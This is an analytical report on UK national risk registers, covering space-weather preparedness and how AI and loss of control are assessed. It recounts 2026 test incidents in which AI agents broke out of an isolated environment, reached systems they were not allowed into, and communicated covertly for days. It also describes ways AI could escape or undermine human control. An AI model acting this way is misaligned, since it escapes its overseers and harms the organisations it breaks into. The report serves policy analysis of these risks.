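Officials plan mostly for consequences that different risks share, rather than writing a separate national plan for each of the 95 risks. For each consequence, the planning assumption is the largest plausible figure from any scenario. If a river flood would force 50,000 people from their homes, a chemical leak 5,000 and a coastal surge 80,000, the planning assumption for evacuation would be 80,000. Officials don't use the risk scores in this calculation, and the chemical leak would change their planning only if it required something the floods don't, such as decontamination.

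Officials then check whether the country could cope with consequences on that scale. The UK government divides what responders need into 23 capabilities and assesses each against the planning assumptions. In 2026 it set up a team for the first time to look for flaws in this assessment. The government says it is now dealing with the "systemic findings", but the assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell how large the gaps are.

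A similar exercise covering the local resilience forums began in September 2024 with a pilot on evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination. Three more rounds have followed, on subjects including water supply, excess deaths, cyber attacks and animal disease. The government says the results have helped departments find gaps between local and national plans.

The department that owns a risk is responsible for planning the response and recovery. The Cabinet Office has a larger role when a risk is catastrophic, and ministers have written that role into the Amber Book, the central government's crisis manual, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). A risk's impact score can therefore affect how much attention it gets from the centre of government. The loss of drinking water, for example, became a catastrophic risk in July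 2026, so it should now get much more.

The score also seems to affect which emergencies officials rehearse. The Cabinet Office oversees one national exercise a year at the highest level (Tier 1). Recent ones have simulated a pandemic and a national power outage, both rated catastrophic. The pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, had three main days and involved central departments, the devolved governments and local forums. Its early findings informed the pandemic strategy of March 2026. At one exercise a year, rehearsing every risk in the classified assessment would take more than 60 years, so most will be tested only through exercises for other risks that have some of the same consequences.

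### What Staffordshire changed

Local planners use the national rating for severe space weather almost unchanged. In the risk matrix that Staffordshire Prepared finalised in April 2025, it has an impact score of 4 and apparently a likelihood of 5–25%, as in the national register. This is reasonable because a solar storm would affect the whole country at once.

It is less reasonable for terrorism. Staffordshire gives attacks in public places a likelihood score of 5 (over 25%), the same as the national score. But the forum's area has only about one-sixtieth of the UK's population. If the national chance were 30% over two years and attacks were spread evenly by population, the chance of one in Staffordshire would be about 0.6%, which scores 2. The forum may have meant to show the national likelihoods, but the matrix has no note saying so.

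Staffordshire's register differs from the national one mostly in which risks it includes. It lists 59, compared with 89 in the national register at the time, and leaves out coastal flooding because the county is landlocked. One score that differs is the impact of a medium-sized chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, which is 4 in Staffordshire but was 3 nationally.

A forum that copies national scores also copies their mistakes. Staffordshire put the loss of drinking water in the lowest impact row of its 2025 matrix, as the national register did until 2026. The UK government says in its guide to the 2026 edition that every local register consistently ranks water supply interruptions as a high priority. That wasn't true of Staffordshire's matrix, though the forum may have revised it since.

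Wales adapts the national assessment more formally. The Welsh Government has its own classified register, which it developed with the four Welsh forums to reflect local conditions.

### What auditors found on space weather

Severe space weather has been on the register since 2011. The Met Office, which assesses the risk, bases its scenario on a storm about as strong as the Carrington event of 1859, the largest on record. Such a storm could disrupt flights for weeks and cause satellite navigation to fail. Some areas could lose power for up to a day, or for months if the storm damaged transformers. In 2022 the Met Office estimated the cost to the UK at about £9 billion, though this figure is very uncertain.

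The government published a preparedness strategy in 2021, ten years after it first listed the risk. The strategy had 12 commitments but no target level of resilience, no cost estimates and no additional funding. The energy department assigned half of one full-time post to coordinating the work, and it stopped formally tracking the commitments in August 2023.

Response plans were the weakest part of the preparations for space weather. In 2023 the energy department asked other departments to summarise the plans for 14 sectors and received six replies. Only the aviation reply described planning specifically for space weather. The others described general plans or plans for power cuts. The energy department separately found some specific planning in the electricity industry. It asked departments for their plans again in 2024, but few replied. The reasons departments gave included competing priorities,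 a lack of resources and having no way to engage with a sector.

The National Audit Office accepted that general plans would help with some of the effects. But a plan for an ordinary storm may assume days of warning and a known location. Forecasters can estimate 18 to 96 hours ahead when a solar eruption will reach Earth, but they can judge its strength reliably only about half an hour before it arrives. Operators might need to shut down vulnerable transformers in that half hour. The auditors found that ministers would probably convene COBR too late for precautions such as closing airspace.

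An exercise in July 2024 found that there were no arrangements for telling local resilience forums that a severe space weather event was under way, so nobody had arranged to warn Staffordshire's planners even though the risk was on their matrix. In December 2024 officials postponed larger simulations, partly because departments still hadn't written plans for their sectors. As of March 2026, space weather wasn't on the forward programme of Tier 1 exercises.

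Nobody had clear authority to fix these problems. The Cabinet Office had divided responsibility among four public bodies, and the coordinating department couldn't make the others act. Damage to microelectronics is an extreme case. The energy department started looking for a team to take responsibility for it in August 2023. The science department took over the coordination in 2025 and raised the number of coordinating staff to two, but it still hadn't found a team by the time of the audit.

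Space weather forecasting advanced much faster than response planning, probably because one agency could run the forecasting centre, while response planning depended on many departments and companies. The Met Office opened the round-the-clock centre in 2014, and forecasters in other countries now use its expertise. The centre's budget is due to rise from £3.7 million in 2024–25 to an average of £11.2 million a year from 2026–27. The UK has also committed about £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite due for launch in 2031.

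It's hard to tell how much of this progress was due to the register. The forecasting centre opened three years after the register listed the risk, so the listing may have prompted it. But electricity is one of the two best-prepared sectors, and National Grid has required new transformers to be highly resilient to solar storms since 2003, eight years before the listing.

### Where the money came from

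The most direct link between the register and spending came in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets. For the first time, the Cabinet Office asked departments which of their bids would reduce the risks in the classified assessment, then advised the Treasury on which bids to favour. Space weather was a large part of the case for five packages of bids, all from the science department. The department told the auditors that the funding had been approved.

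Only one of the five packages was described as new funding. The rest continued or extended existing work, which the Treasury might have funded anyway. No one checked whether the five together would meet the country's needs. The government doesn't know how much it spends on space weather in total, partly because many of the investments also protect against other risks.

A high position on the register also helps people justify spending. UKRI, the government's main research funding body, has paid for a £20 million space weather programme. Its *UK strengthens defenses against severe solar storms* describes space weather as a top-tier risk in the same category as pandemics. This somewhat overstates space weather's rating, since its impact score is 4 and a pandemic's is 5.

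Audits of other prominent risks have also found too little preparation or money. The National Audit Office (NAO) examined droughts, surface-water floods, storms and high temperatures, and concluded that the government was underprepared for extreme weather. CIR Magazine's *UK government underprepared for extreme weather events* reports that the government had dedicated arrangements for responding to these emergencies. However, the NAO's *Cyber security and resilience* page reports that since 2020 the Environment Agency had cut by 40% its forecast of how many more properties would be better protected from flooding.

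Cyber security had similar problems. Departments told auditors that they had scaled back resilience work because of funding constraints, according to Government Transformation's *NAO calls for urgent action as Government faces escalating cyber threat*. More than half of the government's ageing IT systems had no fully funded plan to fix them. These audits show that a prominent place on the register doesn't guarantee funding, but they don't prove that the register had no effect, because spending might have been even lower without it.

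*Are we ready?*, published by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in November 2026, found the plans largely out of date because they dealt with one emergency at a time, such as a power outage or a cyber attack, and not with several at once. The committee wanted a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, according to the UK Parliament. Such a minister might have obtained plans from other departments more easily than the energy department did.

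### Why a high score doesn't justify spending

The matrix leaves out the cost and benefit of any measure, and whether somebody else would pay for it anyway. In this invented example, both measures last five years:

| | Epidemic | Heatwave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over five years | 10% | 4% |
| Deaths if it happens | 3,000 | 800 |
| Likelihood and impact scores | 4 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| Expected deaths | 300 | 32 |
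| Proposed measure | Extra hospital capacity | Shading and cooling in care homes |
| Cost | £100 million | £20 million |
| Reduction in deaths | 5% | 50% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 15 | 16 |
| Cost per death prevented | £6.7 million | £1.25 million |

The epidemic ranks higher than the heatwave on both likelihood and impact, and has more than nine times the expected deaths. But the heatwave measure prevents slightly more deaths for a fifth of the money.

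The answer could change if others would act without government funding. For example, if care home owners would otherwise pay for nine-tenths of the shading and cooling themselves, the government's £20 million would prevent only 1.6 additional deaths, at £12.5 million each, and the hospital capacity would be better value.

One measure can also help with several risks. If the extra hospital capacity prevented another 60 expected deaths in floods, attacks and other emergencies, its cost per death prevented would fall to about £1.3 million, almost the same as for the care homes. An official who considered only the epidemic would leave out most of the deaths it would prevent.

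The published figures for space weather, a 5–25% chance of a £9 billion loss over five years, imply an expected loss of roughly £90 million to £450 million a year. The forecasting centre costs £11.2 million a year, so it would pay for itself if its warnings reduced that loss by about 2.5% to 12%. That seems achievable, but only if people act on the warnings. As far as the government knew, only the electricity and aviation sectors had specific procedures for reducing the impact. The government might therefore do more good by spending the next few million pounds on response plans instead of better forecasts.

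### Do registers disguise political choices?

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) separates assessing risks from managing them. It says that managing risks involves ethical, social, economic and political considerations, and its risk assessment gives no guidance on how to do it. On this view, politicians decide what to do after experts have assessed the risks.

Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty disputed this division in *National risk registers* (2012). They argued that registers present political choices as technical findings, a habit they called security scientism. Someone has to decide which dangers to include, what counts as harm and how to compare different kinds of harm, but the resulting ranking of probabilities and scores seems to follow from the evidence alone. They also thought that registers spread a sense of permanent insecurity, since officials can always find another danger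 to add.

UKHSA's scales support the first part of this argument. An outbreak that killed 500 people would score 4 for deaths on the thresholds published with the 2023 national register, but only 3 on UKHSA's. UKHSA also averages its measures of impact, whereas the government says the most severe consequences drive the national score. These differences reflect officials' choices about how much harm is "significant", rather than mistakes, and those choices affect the ranking.

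The argument has limits, though, because how many people a flood would displace is a factual question, even if how much weight to give displacement is not. Registers can also make political choices easier to dispute, because critics can see what officials included and challenge the government using its own criteria.

In April 2026, the MP Siân Berry (2026) and three colleagues wrote to the minister responsible for the register and the chairs of two parliamentary committees. They pointed out that the register covered cyber attacks by hostile states but not a foreign government using its legal powers over technology companies. It could order a supplier to cut off a service that Britain depends on, or to help with surveillance. The MPs argued that this was plausible and serious enough to meet the register's standard.

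They also anticipated the objection that existing cyber scenarios already covered the danger. A backup system from the same country as the main one still protects against an ordinary cyber attack, but it may be useless if that country's government has ordered its companies to withdraw. Under the 2019 entry rules, a scenario had to add something to those already on the list, and the need for different preparations is a good reason to think this one does.

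The MPs noted that France was moving senior civil servants to open-source software under its own control and that the German armed forces were adopting a similar system. They asked for explicit register entries, a national debate on digital dependence, and publication of the analysis behind the government's handling of chronic technology risks, including AI.

Three months later the government added several digital risks, including disruption to data infrastructure. But neither its announcement nor its guide described an added risk of a foreign government compelling a supplier to act. The letter shows that people can challenge the list once it is published, but officials still decide what goes on it.

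People's ability to challenge the government's assessments also depends on what it releases. In June 2026 the MP Adrian Ramsay told the House of Commons that the government had released an intelligence assessment of ecosystem collapse only after a campaign group made a freedom of information request, and had removed parts of it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th June 2026* (2026). The government has since commissioned a three-year research programme on the subject, including work on early warning systems.

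### What the public expects and has prepared for

Public opinion is another test of whether the government's risk work leads to preparation. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) questioned 10,791 adults between February and May. They came from online panels, so the results leave out people who don't use the internet.

Respondents rated how likely various emergencies were to affect their own area within two years. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

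| Emergency | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Disruptive storm | 51% |
| Extreme cold | 46% |
| Cyber attack on critical infrastructure | 42% |
| Extreme heat | 42% |
| Empty shelves from food supply disruption | 42% |
| Power cut of three days or more | 35% |
| Flooding that might require evacuation | 32% |
| War | 28% |
| Terrorist attack | 25% |

These answers can't be checked directly against the register, because it gives the chance of a severe scenario somewhere in the UK. The changes since 2025 are easier to interpret. The share of respondents who thought war was likely rose from 19%, the largest increase for any emergency, while the share expecting a disruptive storm fell by four points.

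Most people surveyed agreed that preparing for unlikely emergencies was important, but only 13% thought their household was largely or totally prepared. Even that may be an overestimate. 37% said they had enough bottled water for three days, but based on the number of litres respondents reported having, only 4% had enough at the recommended three litres per person per day, and 82% had less than one day's supply.

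Few people thought the authorities were much better prepared. In all, 14% considered the UK as a whole largely or totally prepared, while 82% said the UK government should be fully or largely responsible for preparing for emergencies in their area. In England and Wales, 73% had never heard of local resilience forums.

Official advice seems to help the people who find it. Only 14% of respondents had visited GOV.UK/Prepare, but 74% of those said they had acted on the advice. People who visit the site are probably keener to prepare than most, so a wider campaign might persuade a smaller share. It would also face the most common barrier in the survey, a lack of money, which 29% of respondents said had stopped them from doing more.

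## How has AI been entered in national registers since 2023?

The UK government has listed AI as a chronic risk since August 2023, without publishing a likelihood or impact score for it. In July 2026 it also said that AI worsens other risks, above all cyber attacks. It separately handles AI loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people can't readily stop or correct it. Ministers say that a departmental register includes such scenarios, but they have released very little about it.

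### The first entry

AI first appeared in the UK register in the 2023 edition, according to Tech Monitor (2023). Officials put it in a short section on chronic risks, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and serious and organised crime, and placed none of the four on the matrix. The government gave some measure of the other three, such as the number of people who die from drug-resistant infections each year, but it gave no figure for AI and noted only that its effects were uncertain.

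The entry took up about half a page of a roughly 190-page document. Officials named two possible harms: more misinformation and disinformation, and a less competitive economy if the country handled AI badly. They said AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks, but didn't describe an emergency it might cause. Most of the entry was about policy, including a forthcoming summit on AI safety and a plan for a central team to monitor AI risks.

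If those were the main harms, "chronic" was a reasonable label, because the government deals with chronic risks mostly by changing policy. Ambulance crews and emergency stores can't help with a gradual loss of competitiveness.

Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk. Three years later, as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, Jones spoke to Parliament about the 2026 edition of the register, which still did not score AI separately.

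The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) kept a two-page section on chronic risks, which still included AI. Six months later, the government published a separate, much more detailed analysis of chronic risks.

### AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The analysis has a four-page chapter on AI. It concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The UK government describes these harms:

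- unfair decisions, because models pick up biases from their training data
- distorted outputs, if attackers insert harmful data into that training
- disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and cyber attacks, some of which would need less skill than before
- breaches of privacy and copyright
- job losses, especially in repetitive work, which could also reduce tax revenue
- greater global inequality and higher energy use
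- an arms race between countries, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

Officials also mapped links between AI and seven other risks. Five of these are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of large technology companies, and harm to vulnerable people. The other two are acute. AI could make cyber attacks more sophisticated, and someone might use a frontier model to design a biological weapon. Officials had said in 2023 that AI affected acute risks, and this time they gave examples.

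Officials describe harms in which people misuse AI, rely on flawed systems or lose their jobs to systems that work well. None of these harms involves loss of control, in which operators can't stop a system. Officials come closest to it in their definition of the risk, where they mention that advances in AI could outpace safety measures.

Officials probably left out loss of control deliberately. In the chapter, they cite a 2023 paper on the future risks of frontier AI from the Government Office for Science, which helped to prepare the analysis, and the House of Lords Library cites that paper for its discussion of loss of control. Officials may have omitted the subject because there was little evidence of it in real systems at the time. But they could have included it in the chapter's section on long-term uncertainties without claiming any such evidence.

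The chapter's examples of mitigation are mostly research and advice. They include the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, and a laboratory that studies AI and cyber security. None is an emergency plan, which is unsurprising for a chronic risk. The government warns that the mitigations in the analysis are examples and may not be current policy.

### The request to add loss of control

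In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, said that his agency needed to think about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

In a briefing for a debate the following January, the House of Lords Library described two routes to loss of control, which it took from an international scientific report on AI safety. In the passive route, people stop overseeing a system properly, perhaps because it makes decisions too quickly for them to follow or because they trust it too much. In the active route, the system undermines their control, either because someone designed it to or because its goals conflict with what its operators wanted.

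The passive route resembles a chronic risk, since oversight could weaken over many years without any single emergency. The active route is more like an acute risk, since it could produce a sudden event. A register could therefore need both a chronic and an acute entry.

According to the briefing, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, they would pose a serious risk of doing so.

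In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government would include loss-of-control scenarios in the next National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that officials kept all the risks under review, but did not say whether the scenarios would be included. He said that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covered it, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had an AI risk register that included loss-of-control scenarios.

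Little else about DSIT's register is public. Jarvis said it covered every kind of AI risk that could affect the UK, including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He didn't say how many scenarios it contained, how likely or harmful officials thought they were, who would respond, or whether local resilience forums or infrastructure companies could see it.

The register probably belongs to DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, the team the government promised in 2023. The department set up the team that autumn to coordinate work on reducing the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control.

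According to Jarvis's answer, officials have written loss of control as a set of scenarios, so if they kept it out of the national register, it was not because nobody could describe it. They may have thought the scenarios too unlikely, too similar to existing ones or too uncertain to be useful to emergency planners, but the answer doesn't include a reason.

DSIT received a related question about how the government was coordinating its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, replied on 5 March by describing research (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI was studying whether models could evade human control and whether they tended to act against their operators' wishes. It was also distributing up to £27 million for work on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. In another answer that day, Narayan said the government was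 preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI.

The first answer didn't name a committee, lead department or exercise for loss of control. Research could make such an emergency less likely, but it doesn't determine who would take charge if one happened.

The government had already commissioned a study of loss-of-control emergencies from RAND, which reported in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers prepare ways to contain an incident quickly, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents.

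### The 2026 edition

The new edition, released five months after Jarvis's answer, discusses AI more but still has no published scenario dedicated to it. In its guide, the UK government says it is monitoring how AI affects the risks in the register. Its main example is cyber attacks. AI can automate them, which makes them faster and easier for new attackers to carry out. On the day of publication, the Cabinet Office linked three new cyber risks to the spread of more sophisticated AI.

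Neither the guide nor the announcement describes an emergency caused by an AI system, and the 2023 edition's list of risks didn't include one either. The classified assessment could contain one, because the government doesn't publish some of its most sensitive entries, but Jarvis mentioned only the chronic-risk listing and DSIT's register.

Digital resilience failure is the new risk closest to an AI failure, since hospitals and banks could use the same backup procedures if an AI system caused the breakdown. However, officials based the scenario partly on a faulty software update, which wouldn't evade attempts to fix it as an AI system might.

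AI affects the register mostly through other risks, whose owners have to take chronic risks such as AI into account at every update. For example, the owner of the risk of a cyber attack on a water company should consider whether AI makes an attack more likely, more damaging or both.

If AI increases a risk enough, the score for that risk goes up, but the likelihood bands are so wide that they can hide even a large increase. Suppose AI doubles the chance of each of ten kinds of attack, from 6% to 12% over two years. The expected number of kinds that happen rises from 0.6 to 1.2, but all ten stay in the 5–25% band, so the matrix doesn't change. A doubling from 4% to 8% would have moved all ten up a band.

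The matrix doesn't show how much of any score is due to AI. Readers also can't add up AI's effect across the register, because each owner assesses only one risk.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Ministers soon had a more concrete reason to plan for AI. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement on 7 September, Narayan (2026), by then Minister for AI, described several incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. All involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement.

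The agents had acted in ways their operators didn't intend. One used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Some got into real computer systems they weren't supposed to reach. In one case, hundreds of agents communicated for several days through a channel nobody had meant them to have. Some also tried to get people outside the tests to do things for them.

Narayan stressed that all the incidents took place during testing or development. In some cases the operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards, set an impossible task or told the model that it was in a simulation. He said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

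That is reassuring only if the people running the agents follow those practices. The organisations whose systems the agents affected had met their countries' cyber security standards, but this was not enough to protect them. An emergency planner at such an organisation therefore has to allow for mistakes by AI developers elsewhere.

Narayan also gave evidence that AI was becoming better at cyber attacks. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the tasks would become about 12 times as long in the 18 months between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the register, yet the score for cyber attacks on infrastructure didn't change.

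The unchanged score could be right. A model that can do longer tasks doesn't make attacks 12 times as likely, because someone still has to want to attack, and defenders can use the same models. In two government pilots, AI helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in official systems. But the comparison shows that the technology can advance a long way without any visible change on the matrix.

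The statement included £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how the money would be divided. He also said the government would consider whether its cyber security rules needed to cover autonomous AI more fully. He did not mention the National Risk Register, although the statement came from the Cabinet Office, which compiles it.

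### The October measures

Five weeks later, ministers did refer to loss of control by name. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight.

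The government also announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which includes AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The Cabinet Office said the usual arrangements might not be enough because a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are set up to handle.

The government will also look at how to identify and report near misses, which are incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't. These reports would be especially useful for a risk with so little history. If only one in a hundred failures of control caused serious harm, for example, officials who counted only disasters would have no evidence until about the hundredth failure.

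Most of these measures are plans to consider or develop something, and ministers have yet to work out the details with Parliament and the affected companies. None of the headline measures was a new entry in the register, so the government is preparing an emergency response to AI incidents although the published register has no scenario for one.

### Three ways to list AI

A government can enter AI in its risk assessments in three ways, and each gives different people something to do. This is how they work in the UK:

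| How AI is listed | What officials produce | Who has to act | Use in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scenario of its own | Likelihood and impact scores, and the capabilities needed to respond | A lead department, joined by the Cabinet Office if the risk is catastrophic | None published |
| A driver of other risks | Evidence of how AI changes each emergency | The owners of those other risks | Mainly cyber attacks |
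| A chronic risk | A description of the harms and how they might develop, without scores | Departments, through ordinary policy | Since 2023 |

A separate scenario creates the clearest duty to prepare, because a named department has to plan the response. Roger Hargreaves told the National Resilience Committee that the Cabinet Office took on its share of that duty for catastrophic risks after Covid-19 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

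Eagle defended leaving most planning to departments. She argued that a sector's specialists were the best people to think about its emergencies, and that a separate national body would lack their knowledge. The argument is convincing for floods or animal disease, where one department clearly knows most, but less so for an AI agent that gets into a hospital, a bank and a water company on the same day. Three departments would know about the damage, but the people who understood the cause might be at AISI or at the company that built the model.

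Listing AI as a driver works well when the response would be the same with or without it. A water company that loses control of its pumps has to restore them whether or not the attacker used AI. An attack that uses AI might leave the company less time to react, so it might need to adjust its plan, but it doesn't need a new one.

The approach works badly when AI creates needs that the original emergency doesn't. After an ordinary cyber attack, responders have to repair the affected systems and keep the attacker out. If an AI agent had escaped its operators' control, they might also have to find every running copy, persuade a foreign developer or data centre to shut it down, and check whether it had recruited people or other agents to help. Neither the owner of the water risk nor the owner of any other single risk can arrange all that.

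The chronic listing is better suited to slow changes such as job losses and the weakening of oversight. It lets officials describe several possible futures without choosing a worst case or a probability. But it doesn't require anyone to rehearse a response, and it gives local planners nothing to put in their own registers.

A government could enter AI in all three ways at once, as a chronic risk to employment, a driver of cyber attacks and the cause of an emergency of its own. Climate change is similarly a chronic risk that also makes floods worse. Officials would have to avoid counting the same harm under both AI and cyber attacks.

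### AI in other countries' assessments

The clearest US treatment of AI as a hazard in its own right is in RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risks. AI could be harder to place in the National Risk Register, which the White House ordered in 2025 to cover natural and "malign" risks. A criminal using AI to attack a power company would clearly be a malign risk, but an AI agent that broke into the company while trying to complete a harmless task would fit neither category well.

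Canada's 2023 National Risk Profile left out AI. It also left out cyber attacks and terrorism, so the omission is weak evidence of how seriously Canadian officials take AI.

The Dutch analysis of 2022 and the Swiss report of 2020 came out before the UK's first AI entry, so they can't show how either government has responded to the advances since then. A Swiss entry for AI would also require more than listing it as a chronic risk in the UK, because officials would have to give it a frequency and a cost in francs.

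Ireland could follow AI through its horizon scanning, which would commit officials to watching for changes but not to planning a response.

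## Where would AI fall if it were scored like other hazards?

The UK hasn't published a likelihood or impact score for AI, but two surveys of experts give a rough idea of what the scores might be. In a 2025 Australian survey, the typical answers put loss of control in the same cell of the UK matrix as a pandemic. In an international survey published in 2026, experts gave most of the AI risks they considered at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But neither survey asked the question that the owner of a UK risk has to answer, and that answer could put AI much lower.

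### The Australian stress test

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that wants an AI safety law, published its AI Legislation Stress Test in August 2025. Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, so the charity adapted the UK's method. It described five threats, which Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) sets out for a government consultation on cyber security:

- **Unreliable agent actions.** An AI agent tries to do what its user wants but does it badly, for example by inventing the results of a security test.
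- **Unauthorised agent actions.** A competent agent pursues a goal its user didn't intend, or breaks into a database to reach the goal it was given.
- **Open-weight misuse.** People remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities.** A model helps unskilled people to carry out cyber attacks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
- **Loss of control.** A system escapes its developer, perhaps by copying or improving itself.

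The panel had 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. They came from universities, law firms and AI companies, according to the press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025), which doesn't explain how the organisers chose them. People already worried about AI are probably more willing to fill in such a survey, so the panel may have been more pessimistic than experts in general.

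The organisers asked whether current government measures were adequate, how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it happened. These were the severity levels:

| Level in the stress test | Deaths | Cost (Australian dollars) | Equivalent UK score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1–8 | Under $20 million | 1 |
| Moderate | 9–40 | $20–200 million | 2 |
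| Significant | 41–200 | $200 million–$2 billion | 3 |
| Severe | 201–1,000 | $2–20 billion | 4 |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over $20 billion | 5 |

The bands for deaths match the UK's, and so do the bands for cost when converted at about two Australian dollars to the pound. But the labels differ, because "moderate" harm scores 3 in the UK register and begins at the equivalent of a 2 in the stress test.

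The experts gave these answers:

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least a 55% chance of moderate or greater harm | Harm would be significant or worse | Harm would be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
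| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

Every percentage in the table is a share of the experts. In The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the organisers gave the panel's overall estimates for two of the threats, 40–50% over five years for access to dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control. These are probably the median answers, since intelligence analysts use the same ranges for "realistic possibility" and "highly unlikely".

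### Does loss of control belong beside a pandemic?

The organisers used the UK's assessment as a benchmark and concluded that loss of control was "comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence". The UK scores a 10–20% chance as 4 for likelihood and more than 1,000 deaths as 5 for impact, the same scores it gives a pandemic.

But the 10–20% is the chance of any harm of at least about nine deaths or A$20 million, while the UK's 5–25% is the chance of a pandemic as bad as the scenario. To compare the two, we need the chance that loss of control causes a catastrophe, which the experts weren't asked to estimate.

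That chance depends on how many harmful incidents would become catastrophic. Suppose there is a 15% chance of at least moderate harm:

| Share of harmful incidents that become catastrophic | Chance of a catastrophe over five years | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 4 |
| 20% | 3% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.75% | 2 |

Loss of control stays in the same column as a pandemic only if more than a third of its harmful incidents would be catastrophic. The share is far smaller for most hazards, because small floods and cyber attacks greatly outnumber large ones. Loss of control might be different, because a system that nobody can stop could keep doing harm. Operators regained control in the incidents of summer 2026, which is weak evidence against this.

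The finding that 54% of experts chose "catastrophic" can't fill the gap, because it only measures how many of them thought a harmful incident would typically be that bad. They may have been picturing anything from an average case to the worst one.

It is also unclear how many individual experts would have put loss of control in the same cell as a pandemic. If the median likelihood was 10–20%, at least half the panel chose that range or a higher one, and 54% chose "catastrophic". As few as 4% could have given both answers. The overlap is probably much larger, but the organisers would need to report each expert's pair of answers to show it.

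The top impact score has no upper limit, so even if loss of control did belong in that cell, it could be far less deadly than a pandemic with the same impact score.

The organisers also claimed that all five AI threats exceeded traditional dangers such as terrorist attacks on public transport. This claim has the same weakness: most experts thought unreliable agents were likely to cause moderate harm, but one failed software project at a large company could cost A$20 million.

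The figure for dangerous capabilities also needs to be converted to a two-year period, because someone who uses AI to build a weapon is a malicious actor and the UK assesses malicious risks over two years. If the risk were constant over time, a 40–50% chance over five years would be about 18–24% over two. That would lower the likelihood score from 5 to 4, even before adjusting for the low threshold of harm.

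The scores could also be too high or too low because the organisers described severity in the press release as deaths per year, while the UK scores the harm from a single emergency. For example, a threat that killed 250 Australians a year for five years would be "severe" by yearly deaths but "catastrophic" by total deaths.

### The Delphi study

A survey can avoid the mismatch between likelihood and severity by asking for the chance of each level of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

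The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, found experts through its own database, professional networks, colleagues' nominations and a public self-nomination form. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk. Of the 826 people in the two groups whose responses the team could track, 163 took part. Most of the panel lived in North America or Europe, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company.

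Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming those groups would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

With no new precautions, the average chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are some of the highest, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper's main text gives them:

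| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Of the 24 rows, AI misalignment, in which a system acts against people's goals or values, is the closest to loss of control. But "dangerous capabilities" also covers harm from misaligned systems, along with misuse and accidents, so neither row gives a precise estimate of the risk of losing control.

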